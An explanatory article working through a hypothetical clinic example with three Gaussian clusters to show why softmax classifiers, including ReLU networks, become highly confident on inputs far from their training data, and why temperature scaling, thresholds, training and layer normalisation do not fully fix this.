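# Why a classifier trained on three clusters of data is confidently wrong about inputs far from them

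## What is the example, and what does the classifier say about an unfamiliar patient?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes. It learns from examples whose class people already know, such as photographs labelled with the animal in them or scans labelled with a diagnosis. Most modern classifiers output a probability for every class, which in medicine or driving could help to decide when a person should take over. But the probability for one class can be close to 1 even when the input resembles none of the training examples. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that the process behind the training data would almost never produce it.

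The effect appears even with two measurements and three classes, a problem small enough to work by hand. It does not depend on large networks or messy data.

### Three clusters of patients

In our example, a clinic chooses treatment A, B or C for each patient, using two measurements and records of which treatment worked for each past patient. *CSC 311* (Nezhadi, 2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of Toronto, uses the same format for a diabetes example, with white blood cell count and glucose as the measurements and an elliptical cloud of patients for each class.

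The clinic's records form three round clusters, with equal numbers of A, B and C patients. On each scale, zero is the average over all patients and one unit is the standard deviation within a cluster, a measure of how widely its patients spread. The cluster centres lie 4 units from the origin at 90, 210 and 330 degrees, with A at (0, 4), B at (−3.46, −2) and C at (3.46, −2). Within a cluster, patients follow a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution: the density at distance d from the centre is e^(−d²/2) times the density at the centre. Any two centres are 6.9 units apart, so the clusters barely overlap, and the best possible rule picks the wrong treatment for only about one patient in 1,900.

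The clinic is hypothetical. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) uses a similar geometry in a synthetic experiment, with three Gaussian clusters whose centres are equally spaced.

### From measurements to probabilities

A classifier of the usual kind turns the two measurements into probabilities in two steps. It first computes a raw score for each treatment, which can be positive or negative and which practitioners call a logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

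p(A|x) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B) + e^(z_C))

Here x is the patient's pair of measurements and z_A, z_B and z_C are the logits. The three outputs are positive and add up to one. They depend only on the differences between the logits, because adding the same number to all three logits leaves the outputs unchanged. The classifier recommends the treatment with the largest output, and that output is its confidence, which Malinin and Gales call max probability.

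Training determines how the logits depend on the measurements by minimizing the average cross-entropy loss over past patients. For each patient, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the treatment that worked. The loss is 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, 0.69 for one half, and 6.9 for 0.001, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. With unlimited data, the average loss is lowest when the classifier's outputs equal the true class posterior, which is the actual share of A, B and C cases among patients with those measurements.

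For the three clusters it is possible to write that ideal classifier down. Let u_k be the unit vector (an arrow of length 1) pointing from the origin towards cluster k. The density of cluster k at x is then proportional to e^(−|x − 4u_k|²/2). Expanding the square gives an exponent with the parts −|x|²/2, 4(u_k·x) and −8. Since −|x|²/2 and −8 are the same for every treatment, they cancel when softmax divides by the sum, which leaves the logit

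z_k = 4(u_k·x)

The dot product u_k·x measures how far the patient lies in the direction of cluster k. If x₁ and x₂ are the patient's first and second measurements, the scores are z_A = 4x₂, z_B = −3.46x₁ − 2x₂ and z_C = 3.46x₁ − 2x₂. In slides for a machine-learning course at the University of Waterloo, Poupart (2023) derives the general result that Gaussian classes with the same shape always lead to a softmax of linear scores.

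The term −|x|²/2 makes a cluster's density shrink towards zero for patients far from the cluster, but it cancels and so has no influence on the probabilities. This is the ideal classifier for the clinic's population, so too few records or a poor fit cannot explain any strange output.

### A patient at (10, 10)

Suppose a patient arrives with a value of 10 on both measurements. The logits are 40 for A, about −54.6 for B and about 14.6 for C. A's logit is about 25.4 higher than C's, the next highest, so the classifier gives treatment A all of the probability except about e^(−25.4), or one part in a hundred billion.

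The clinic has never seen a patient like this one. The patient is 11.7 standard deviations from the centre of cluster A, the nearest, 13.7 from the centre of C and 18.0 from the centre of B. The density of patients at (10, 10) is about 3×10^(−30) of the density at a cluster centre. For a round cloud in two dimensions, this ratio is also the chance that a patient from cluster A would land at least this far from its centre. If all of the world's roughly eight billion people belonged to cluster A, the chance of finding at least one of them this far out would be about 2 in 10^20. Herta and Voigt (2019), in *Radial Prediction Layers*, call an input novel when the probability of drawing it as a training example is approximately zero, and this patient easily meets that definition.

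The classifier is slightly more confident about the unfamiliar patient at (10, 10) than about an ordinary patient. For a patient at the exact centre of cluster A, the logits are 16, −8 and −8, which leaves a combined probability of about 8 parts in 10^11 for the other two treatments. For the unfamiliar patient, the probability left for the treatments the classifier doesn't predict is roughly an eighth as large.

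At (0, 0), by contrast, the classifier is as unsure as it can be, since all three logits are zero and each treatment gets a probability of one third. The origin is four standard deviations from every cluster centre, but about six of every 10,000 patients from the three clusters would fall within one unit of it. The density there is about a thousandth of the density at a cluster centre, though still more than 10^26 times the density at (10, 10).

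The example also includes the midpoint between the centres of A and C, and a point with the same first measurement as the patient at (10, 10) but a second measurement about 4.2 units lower.

| Patient at | Distance to nearest centre | Density, relative to a cluster centre | Recommendation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4), centre of A | 0 | 1 | A | all but 8 parts in 10^11 |
| (1.73, 1), midway between A and C | 3.5 | 5×10^(−3) | A or C | one half |
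| (0, 0) | 4 | 10^(−3) | A, B or C | one third |
| (10, 5.77) | 10.2 | 8×10^(−23) | A or C | one half |
| (10, 10) | 11.7 | 3×10^(−30) | A | all but 1 part in 10^11 |

The density and confidence columns show no obvious relation. Confidence depends instead on the distance to the nearest boundary between treatments. The boundaries are three straight lines that start at the origin and run outwards between the clusters without end. Away from the origin, the gap between the two highest logits is 6.9 times the distance to the nearest boundary, so a patient two thirds of a unit from it gets a confidence of 99%. The patient at (10, 10) is 3.66 units from the nearest boundary and the centre of cluster A is 3.46 units from its nearest boundaries, so the patient gets slightly higher confidence. The point (10, 5.77) is almost as remote as that patient but gets an even split because it lies on a boundary.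 Since the boundaries spread apart as they run outwards, most remote points are far from all of them and get high confidence.

Other examples have the same structure. Herta and Voigt trained a neural network on points arranged in spirals on a plane, and it assigned a test point far from every spiral to one class with high probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The classifier doesn't calculate whether the picture looks like either animal, so it may label the airplane a dog with high confidence if the picture happens to contain the features that separate dogs from cats.

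### In what sense the answer is wrong

If the patient at (10, 10) came from one of the three clusters, the classifier would be right to give cluster A a probability of 1 − 10^(−11). But the patient may not belong to any of them, and softmax divides the whole probability among the known classes whatever the input. Herta and Voigt call this the closed-world assumption. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, make the same point with a program that reads handwritten zip codes and receives a page with a bug splattered across it. The program has no "none of the above" option, so it has to spread its probability over the ten digits.

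Suppose that one patient in a million belongs to a fourth group, which is absent from the clinic's records, is centred on (10, 10) and has the same spread as the others. Treatment A harms these patients. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the new patient belongs to the fourth group rather than to one of the three known clusters are about 10^24 to 1. If these patients were instead scattered evenly over a square 100 units on a side around the origin, the odds would still be more than 10^20 to 1. At this distance, almost any allowance for patients of an unknown kind, however small, outweighs the evidence for cluster A. The classifier makes no such allowance, so it recommends the harmful treatment with near certainty.

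A fourth group is plausible because real clinics do meet patients unlike those in their records. *Trust Issues* (2020) removed whole groups of patients, including newborns and elective admissions, from the medical records used for training and then treated them as the unfamiliar cases. Of all these groups, the newborns in one dataset differed from the training patients on the largest share of measurements. *Trust Issues* also argues that a clinical yes-or-no problem is very unlikely to acquire a new class, so one of the old answers usually still applies to the unfamiliar patient. Similarly, the fourth group in the three-cluster example need not require a new treatment D, since B may be right for them.

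The recommendation has some support in the records, where a high second measurement goes with treatment A, because this patient's second measurement is very high. If the rule that separates the treatments inside the clusters also held at (10, 10), A would be the correct choice. Doctors extrapolate this way too. But the patient's first measurement is also very high, which is typical of C patients, and no past patient had both. The clinic can't tell from the data whether the rule holds that far out.

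Routine testing would not expose this problem, because a test set from the same clinic would contain nobody near (10, 10). On new patients from the three clusters, the ideal classifier's recommendation is right more than 99.9% of the time. The classifier is also perfectly calibrated on these patients, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, among patients given an 80% probability that a treatment will work, it works for 80%. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of uncertainty estimates on synthetic data, separately examines whether the probabilities are calibrated, whether uncertainty decreases as the training data grow, and whether it increases away from the bulk of the training data. The three-cluster classifier's uncertainty does not reliably increase away from the data, even though the classifier is calibrated.

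If the clinic gives this patient treatment A and the patient recovers, the classifier made the right choice, but the recovery does not support its stated certainty. That certainty implies that A would fail for only one in a hundred billion patients with these measurements. The clinic would need records of hundreds of billions of such patients, rather than just this one, to check a failure rate that low.

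## Why does confidence grow as an input moves away from the data?

The classifier in the clinic example falls short of full certainty about the patient at (10, 10) by only one part in a hundred billion. Since softmax responds only to the differences between logits, the odds of A over C are

p(A|x) / p(C|x) = e^(z_A − z_C)

Each extra unit in the gap between two classes' logits multiplies the odds between those classes by e, about 2.7. In the clinic's classifier, every logit is a dot product with x, so a patient twice as far from the origin in the same direction has gaps twice as large. The odds therefore grow exponentially with distance from the origin.

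### Three wedges with no outer edge

The growth in confidence is easier to follow if we make the logits a quarter as large, so that z_k = u_k·x. The weights u_k would be ideal if the clusters had the same centres but were twice as wide. The boundaries between the treatments stay the same.

At distance d outwards from the origin towards (10, 10) and beyond, a patient's logits are 0.71d for A, 0.26d for C and −0.97d for B, so A's logit exceeds C's by 0.45d.

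| Distance from the origin | Distance to nearest cluster centre | Lead of A's logit over C's | Probability of A | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 0.45 | 55% | 35% |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.24 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.48 | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 17.4 | 8.97 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

Moving out from the origin along the 45-degree line, the patient comes closest to cluster A after about 3 units. Beyond that point the patient moves away from every cluster, yet the odds of A over C keep doubling every 1.5 units. The classifier is 99.5% confident at the centre of cluster A, and it exceeds that confidence about 12 units out along the line, where the nearest cluster centre is almost 10 units away.

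The same happens in other directions, at different rates. A has the highest logit in every direction between 30 and 150 degrees, B between 150 and 270, and C in the remaining third. The plane splits into three wedges that meet at the origin and extend outward forever. At distance d, in a direction that makes an angle φ with the nearest boundary, the gap between the two highest logits is 1.73·d·sin φ. Along the middle of a wedge, the gap grows by 1.5 per unit of distance. One degree from a boundary, it grows by only 0.03 per unit, and the confidence doesn't reach 99% until the patient is about 150 units from the origin. At a distance of 10, the classifier is more than 99% confident in about three quarters of all directions. At 20 the share is 87%, and at 100 more than 97%.

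Near a boundary, a change in the input can also switch the classifier from near-certainty in one recommendation to near-certainty in another. Suppose the first measurement of the patient at (10, 10) rises while the second stays at 10. At 17.3 the patient reaches the boundary between A and C, where the clinic's ideal classifier gives the two equal probability. At 20 it recommends C with 99.99% confidence.

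### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

Few people would use a purely linear classifier for scans or photographs. A neural network's logits can be nonlinear in the input, so in principle they could move back towards each other outside the data. In one very common kind of network, however, the logits eventually become linear along any straight path away from the data.

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit adds up its inputs with certain weights, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is therefore either on, and passes on its sum, or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network only multiplies by weights and adds constants, and a chain of such steps collapses into a single one:

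f(x) = Vx + a

Here f(x) is the list of logits, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a vector with one constant per class. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives explicit formulas for V and a in terms of the network's weights.

A different pattern of on and off units gives a different V and a. Each unit contributes one linear inequality, so the inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides. The region is convex, meaning it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. The same description applies to networks with convolutional layers, skip connections, and average or max pooling, and to those with leaky ReLU units, which output a small fraction of a negative sum instead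 of zero.

A network with a single measurement t and two hidden units shows what this allows. Let the gap between the logits of A and C be

z_A − z_C = 2·max(0, t − 1) − 3·max(0, t − 3)

Below t = 1 both units are off and the gap is zero. Between 1 and 3 it rises to 4, which gives A a probability of 98%. After 3 the second unit makes the gap fall by 1 per unit of t, and it returns to zero at t = 7. Beyond that point C leads, and at t = 11.6 the classifier is 99% confident in C. If all the training data lay below t = 4, A would never trail C in the data, but the classifier would choose treatment C with near certainty for every patient beyond 11.6. The slope of the gap's last linear piece determines which class wins far away and how confidence changes there. Confidence can therefore fall for a while as an input moves away from the data, and the class that wins far away can differ from the class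 of the nearest data.

Every ray from the origin has such a last piece. The regions are convex, so if two points on a ray lie in the same region, the whole stretch between them does too. A ray therefore can't leave a region and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

### The theorem of Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf

Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues applies to a ReLU classifier if the matrix V has no two identical rows in any of the classifier's regions. Then for almost every input x and any ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that the classifier gives class k a probability of at least 1 − ε at αx. That probability tends to 1 as α grows without limit.

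The proof repeats the calculation for the three wedges in the last region of the ray. Inside that region, the logit of class k at αx is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. Let k* be the class with the largest v_k·x. Because the rows all differ, two classes can tie for the largest value only in exceptional directions, which together have zero volume, and this is what "almost every" means in the theorem. The probability of k* is

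1 / (1 + Σ e^(α(v_k − v_k*)·x + a_k − a_k*))

where the sum runs over the other classes. In each exponent α multiplies a negative number, so all the exponents fall towards minus infinity, the sum vanishes and the probability tends to 1. The constants a_k only shift the distance at which this happens. For the same reason the ray need not start at the origin.

The clinic's ideal classifier is the simplest case. It has a single region covering the whole plane, with rows 4u_A, 4u_B and 4u_C and constants of zero. Its exceptional directions are the three boundaries, along which the two neighbouring classes have equal probability at any distance.

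Confidence would also stay bounded if the two leading classes had the same row in the last region, because the gap between their logits would stay constant and neither class's probability could approach one. Hein and colleagues find this hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway, and identical rows in one region would exempt only the inputs in that region. The exception is easy to arrange in a tiny network. In the two-unit network above, both units are off for every t below 1, so confidence stays at one half however far t falls. This is rare in wide networks. If the weights of a first-layer unit point in a random direction, the unit is off in the far part of a given ray with probability one half, and a hundred independent units would all be off with a probability of about 1 in 10^30. Training does not leave the weights random, but there is no known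 way to train a network to satisfy the exception, and Hein and colleagues call that question completely open.

### How far is far?

The theorem guarantees a distance at which confidence reaches any chosen level but gives no formula for it, so in principle the last region might begin only at absurdly large values. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that outside the range of the training data, the outputs of a trained two-layer ReLU network quickly converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin. The proof assumes extremely wide networks trained by gradient descent, but experiments with other depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes show the same pattern. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that the argument from regions holds for any weights because it concerns what the architecture can represent, whereas the result about speed depends on training because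 it concerns what gradient descent converges to.

A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes inputs can grow without bound. Pixel values can't, because they only range from black to white, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They tested the effect anyway by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour images. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but when the researchers forced those values back within the range, the networks still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images. Networks trained to be unsure about noise also became highly confident, but only at larger factors.

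Some medical inputs, such as dates, can lie arbitrarily far beyond the training data. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, study classifiers that predict the stage of a person's disease from a brain scan, the person's earlier scans and scores, and the date of the prediction. They prove that ordinary ReLU classifiers become overconfident about long-term predictions. This is a practical concern in their data, where the training scans come from 2005 to 2008 and some test scans from as late as 2025.

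The clinic's classifier reaches eleven nines of confidence at a distance of only 14 from the origin, because the clusters are tight and the ideal logits are steep. How confident it can be about a real patient depends on how steeply the gaps between logits grow just outside the data and how far out patients can be.

### Temperature and thresholds

Temperature scaling is a common fix for overconfident classifiers. After training, developers divide every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out examples. A T above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and makes the probabilities more even.

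Dividing the logits of the clinic's ideal classifier by 4 gives the milder classifier in the table, which has the same confidence at distance d as the original has at d/4. Temperature scaling stretches the map of confidence outwards but keeps its shape, so the three wedges remain and confidence in them still tends to 1. The same is true of any ReLU network at any finite temperature T, because a growing gap between logits still grows after it is divided by a constant.

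The clinic's own data also wouldn't lead anyone to choose T = 4. The ideal classifier is already calibrated on patients from the three clusters, so tuning T on held-out patients would give T = 1, which changes nothing. Setting T to 4 would lower a justified 99% confidence to about 75%, and the patient at (10, 10) would still get treatment A with 99.8% confidence. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* that temperature scaling can improve modern networks' calibration on familiar inputs, but unfamiliar inputs may still get confident outputs.

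Another common safeguard is a confidence threshold, below which the classifier refers the patient to a doctor. With a threshold of 99%, the clinic would refer the patient midway between clusters A and C, who is unusual but of a kind the clinic occasionally sees, and would treat the patient at (10, 10) without review. Raising the threshold would refer more of the ordinary patients before it referred this one, because the classifier is more confident about this patient than about one at the centre of a cluster. Hein and colleagues show that neither safeguard solves the problem for ReLU networks in general.

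### Other scores built on softmax

A developer might look for doubt in some other function of the softmax outputs, or in disagreement between several networks. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, examined four scores of this kind:

- the largest softmax probability;
- the variance of each class's probability across several networks, averaged over the classes;
- the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is zero when one class has everything and highest when all classes are equal;
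- the mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual networks, and is high when each network is sure but they disagree.

Ulmer and Cinà let one feature of the input grow without limit while the others stay fixed. Something similar happens in a clinic when somebody records one value in the wrong unit, because a glucose reading in milligrams per decilitre is about 18 times the same reading in millimoles per litre. For ReLU networks, Ulmer and Cinà prove that all four scores converge to fixed values, assuming that in the last region along this path the matrix V of each network has no zero entries, so that each logit responds to each feature.

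The slope of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). As p approaches 0 or 1, this slope shrinks exponentially while the logits keep changing at a constant rate, so p almost stops changing. If this happens in every network in a group, the average and variance of their probabilities also almost stop changing.

The softmax probabilities converge along the path even without the assumption that V has no zero entries. Each probability is an exponential of a linear function divided by a sum of such exponentials, and a ratio of this form always has a limit along a line. In the clinic's ideal classifier, for example, the logit of A is 4x₂, which does not depend on the first measurement, so V has a zero entry. Confidence in C still tends to 1 as the first measurement grows.

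The level at which a score settles matters more. For a single network, Ulmer and Cinà show that the confidence tends to 1 if, in addition, no two classes have the same entry in V for the growing feature. With several networks, the score can settle at any level. If each network becomes confident in a different class, the averaged probabilities stay spread out and the mutual information stays high, which would correctly flag the patient. If they all become confident in the same class, the scores indicate no uncertainty. In both cases the score stops changing with distance, so a patient 2,000 units out may score no higher for uncertainty than one 200 units out.

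Their experiments on a synthetic dataset, two classes shaped like interlocking half moons, are consistent with this. Large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty appeared for a single network and for two ways of combining several predictions. These areas were less apparent for an ensemble trained to make its members differ. Along the decision boundaries, however, the scores remained sensitive to small changes even far from the data. In one of the plots, about 6% of the points had a matrix V with a zero entry, all of them in the same corner region.

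Akhavan Attar and colleagues describe a problem that the flattening causes in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of classes containing the right one with a chosen probability. Ideally the set is small for easy inputs and large for hard ones. The usual procedures compute the set from softmax probabilities. Once the confidence passes about 99%, the slope p(1 − p) is close to zero, so an input at distance d from the decision boundary gets almost the same score as one at distance 10d. For the milder classifier in the table, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence on the 45-degree line to exactly 1 from about 37 units onwards, so the output is identical at 40 and at 400.

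Akhavan Attar and colleagues avoid the flattening by using the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which is close to the largest logit and keeps growing where softmax has gone flat. They treat a high value as a sign of a familiar, easy input and expect low values far outside the training data. In the clinic example, however, the value is 16 at the centre of cluster A and 40 at (10, 10), so the remote patient would look more familiar than the most typical one. Using the logits instead of softmax doesn't solve the problem here, because the linear logits themselves grow with distance from the data. Experiments are needed to show whether the logits of a large network behave this way on realistic inputs, and the results may differ between kinds of data.

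### Networks whose logits stay bounded

In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) prove that if the probability of a class tends to 1 along a ray, the gap between its logit and each of the others must grow without limit. A network with bounded logits therefore can't become arbitrarily confident. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored points, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

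Older networks often used activation functions that level off, such as tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, or the sigmoid, which ranges from 0 to 1. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that along any ray, the output of a tanh network tends to a constant that depends only on the direction. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) shows that networks with a single input approach this constant exponentially fast. As the input grows, the sum inside each first-layer unit grows in proportion to it, and the unit's output soon becomes indistinguishable from one of its extreme values. If the unit's weight is zero, its sum and output do not change. Every later layer therefore receives inputs that are constant except for a remainder that shrinks exponentially.

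With saturating units such as tanh, the logits level off far from the data, so confidence stops growing with distance. Training determines the level it settles at, which is below 1 but may be high. In a two-class problem, a logit gap of 7 already gives 99.9% confidence. If a tanh network has learned to separate two clusters by a gap that large, and its units are nearly saturated inside the clusters, an input far beyond one cluster gets much the same gap as the cluster itself.

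Replacing ReLU with a similar activation function does not help. According to *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, the proof of linear behaviour along a ray also holds for any continuous activation that approaches ReLU for large inputs, such as Swish. The same reasoning should apply to GELU, which also approaches ReLU for large inputs, though Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether their own results extend to it.

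Normalisation layers matter more for current networks. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's outputs separately for each input so that they have the same average and spread. However large the input, the next layer receives numbers of ordinary size. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the logits stay bounded and the confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalisation does not limit the logits in this way, because after training it rescales every input using fixed averages taken from the training data, so an extreme input remains extreme.

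The clinic example shows how much the bound helps. Suppose the classifier first rescales every patient's pair of measurements to a length of 4, the distance of the cluster centres from the origin, and then applies the ideal weights. This roughly approximates what layer normalisation does inside a network. The patient at (10, 10) moves to (2.83, 2.83), where A leads C by 7.2 and the confidence in A is 99.9%. The lead is far smaller than before and no longer depends on how far out the patient is, but the clinic would still give treatment A.

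In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) derive a bound on the expected output of infinitely wide networks trained to fit numerical targets with a squared-error loss. Without layer normalisation, there is always some training set for which the expected output grows without limit. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every finite training set. They saw the same pattern when they trained small networks, with two layers of 128 units, on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the data, the standard network continued the trend at the edge, while the versions with layer normalisation levelled off.

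The guarantee does not directly cover the clinic's problem, because classifiers train on cross-entropy rather than squared error and real networks have finite width. Even where it applies, the bound grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Ziomek and colleagues also show that the guarantee depends on the training process. Each network with layer normalisation has a limit on the size of its output, but there may be no single limit that holds for all such networks that fit a training set as well as possible. The architecture alone therefore does not keep the limit low enough for the probabilities to reflect uncertainty.

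## Why does ordinary training not teach the classifier to doubt?

Neither softmax nor the usual network architectures make a classifier unsure far from the data, so any doubt would have to come from training. The clinic's training data are pairs of measurements x and successful treatments y, and the probability of such a pair is a product of two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x)

The first factor is the class posterior, and the second is the input density, or how common patients with those measurements are. At (10, 10) the input density is almost zero, but the class posterior does not reflect this.

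### What the loss leaves out

The log of the joint probability p(x, y) is log p(y|x) + log p(x). Cross-entropy training raises the average of the first term over the clinic's records and does not use the second. A model trained this way is called discriminative. A generative classifier instead learns p(x|y), the distribution of measurements within each class, and derives the class posterior from it by Bayes' rule. Argouarc'h, Desbouvries and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generative vs. Discriminative Modeling Under the Lens of Uncertainty Quantification* that the discriminative approach is usually more convenient because observations tend to have many dimensions and labels few. For example, a distribution over three treatments is much easier to model than a distribution over every possible scan.

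Training also fits the class posterior only where there are patients. With unlimited records, the average loss of a classifier with outputs q(y|x) is

∫ p(x) [−Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x)] dx

where the sum runs over the treatments. An error at x therefore counts in proportion to p(x). Take a second classifier that differs from the clinic's only within one unit of (10, 10), where it recommends B with the confidence that the original has in A. About one patient in 10^27 falls in that disc, so the expected loss rises by about 2×10^(−26). In any real set of records the disc is empty, and the two classifiers have exactly the same training loss. So does a third, which gives each treatment a probability of one third there.

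The loss alone therefore can't determine the answer at (10, 10). The clinic's classifier has linear logits, so the weights that fit patients inside the clusters also set the logits everywhere else, including at that point.

The features a network learns can also fail to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, and its internal representations of the two overlapped heavily. A standard score for unfamiliarity, computed from those representations, ranked a random dog above a random familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

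### Why the weights keep growing

Although the loss contains no term for remote patients, training can raise the confidence they get by enlarging the weights. Suppose the clinic has 300 records, 100 for each treatment. The ideal rule classifies all of them correctly with a probability of about 85%. If it does, multiply all its weights by a factor s. For a patient whose correct logit leads the other two by g₁ and g₂, the loss becomes

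ln(1 + e^(−s·g₁) + e^(−s·g₂))

Both leads are positive, so the loss falls as s rises. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite set of weights minimizes the loss.

Doubling the clinic's ideal weights therefore lowers the training loss, even though the original weights are right for the population. A patient between two clusters who should get 80% for one treatment now gets 94%. At (10, 10), the total probability of the other treatments falls from one part in 10^11 to one part in 10^22.

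Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast this happens under gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is a fixed vector that points in the direction with the widest gap between the classes, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The same growth provably occurs for softmax with several classes. The growth is slow, because each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds the same amount to the length of the weights. If the clinic's records nearest the boundaries are one unit away from them, that amount is about 1.3, and going from the ideal length of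 4 to a length of 8 takes roughly a thousand times as many steps.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, far beyond the usual stopping point:

| Passes through the data | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
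| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

The network's error rate on held-out pictures fell steadily, but its loss on them more than doubled because it became more confident in its remaining mistakes.

The weights stop growing if the classes overlap in the records. With tens of thousands of patients, a few would lie on the wrong side of a boundary, and larger weights would raise the loss on those patients so much that the total loss has its minimum at finite weights, close to the ideal ones. But a model with more parameters than examples can usually separate its training data even when some labels are noise. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-class linear model of this kind and shows that if gradient descent runs to convergence, the model's expected loss on new data is unbounded and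 its probabilities remain miscalibrated.

Developers commonly try to prevent this in two ways. Early stopping ends training before the weights have grown too far, and weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Wu and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. Their stopping time depends on the true weights, so the result shows what good tuning could achieve but doesn't tell developers when to stop. They also find that early stopping resembles weight decay, in that the two sequences of solutions never differ in direction by more than 45 degrees.

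At best, early stopping or weight decay would give the clinic its ideal classifier, which is certain at (10, 10). A stronger penalty would shrink the weights further, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. To lower the confidence at (10, 10) to 90%, the weights would have to shrink from length 4 to about 0.35, and confidence at the centre of cluster A would then be only 80%.

### The exact posterior is certain too

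The clinic's ideal classifier is the exact class posterior. Since the clusters have equal numbers of patients, Bayes' rule gives

p(A|x) = p(x|A) / (p(x|A) + p(x|B) + p(x|C))

At (10, 10) the densities, relative to the density at a cluster centre, are about 3×10^(−30) for A, 3×10^(−41) for C and 2×10^(−71) for B. All three are negligible, but A's is a hundred billion times larger than C's, and the posterior depends only on the ratios between them. *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) notes that when p(x) is extremely low, a classifier that uses the posterior still picks the most likely label "out of all tail events".

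Bayes' rule correctly gives the probability that the patient belongs to A, assuming that the patient belongs to A, B or C. The mistake is to rely on that closed-world assumption for a patient who probably doesn't satisfy it. Classifiers that don't use softmax can make the same assumption. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, gives the example of the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that divides the whole space in two with a flat boundary and so also assigns a class to every point.

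A different quantity, the typicality index, would show that something is wrong. It is the chance that a random member of a class would be at least as improbable under that class as x is. At (10, 10) it is practically zero for all three clusters, so the patient is implausible as a member of any of them. Dümbgen, Igl and Munk (2008) discuss the index in *P-values for classification* and remark that if the numbers attached to the classes are meant to express plausibility, there is no compelling reason for them to add up to one.

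Another way out is to change the assumption. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) adds a second source of inputs, an "out" distribution, to the probability model. The class posterior is then a weighted average:

p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) p(in|x) + p(y|x, out) p(out|x)

Suppose, as before, that one patient in a million comes from outside the three clusters and could be anywhere in a square 100 units on a side, and that each treatment is equally likely to suit such a patient. Confidence in A then drops to one third at (10, 10) but changes by about one part in a billion at the centre of cluster A.

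### What if cluster B were wider?

Even if the patient does belong to one of the three clusters, the recommendation depends on how quickly each cluster thins out far from its centre. Let cluster B have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 and leave everything else unchanged. Its density at distance d from the centre is now proportional to e^(−d²/8)/4, where the 4 appears because the same number of patients cover four times the area. The natural logarithms of the densities at (10, 10), relative to the centre of cluster A, are:

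| Cluster | B has standard deviation 1 | B has standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −68.0 | −68.0 |
| B | −162.6 | −42.0 |
| C | −93.4 | −93.4 |

B's log-probability is now 26 units higher than A's, which corresponds to odds of about 190 billion to one. The exact posterior has gone from putting nearly all its probability on treatment A to putting nearly all of it on treatment B, although the patient is much closer to the centre of A.

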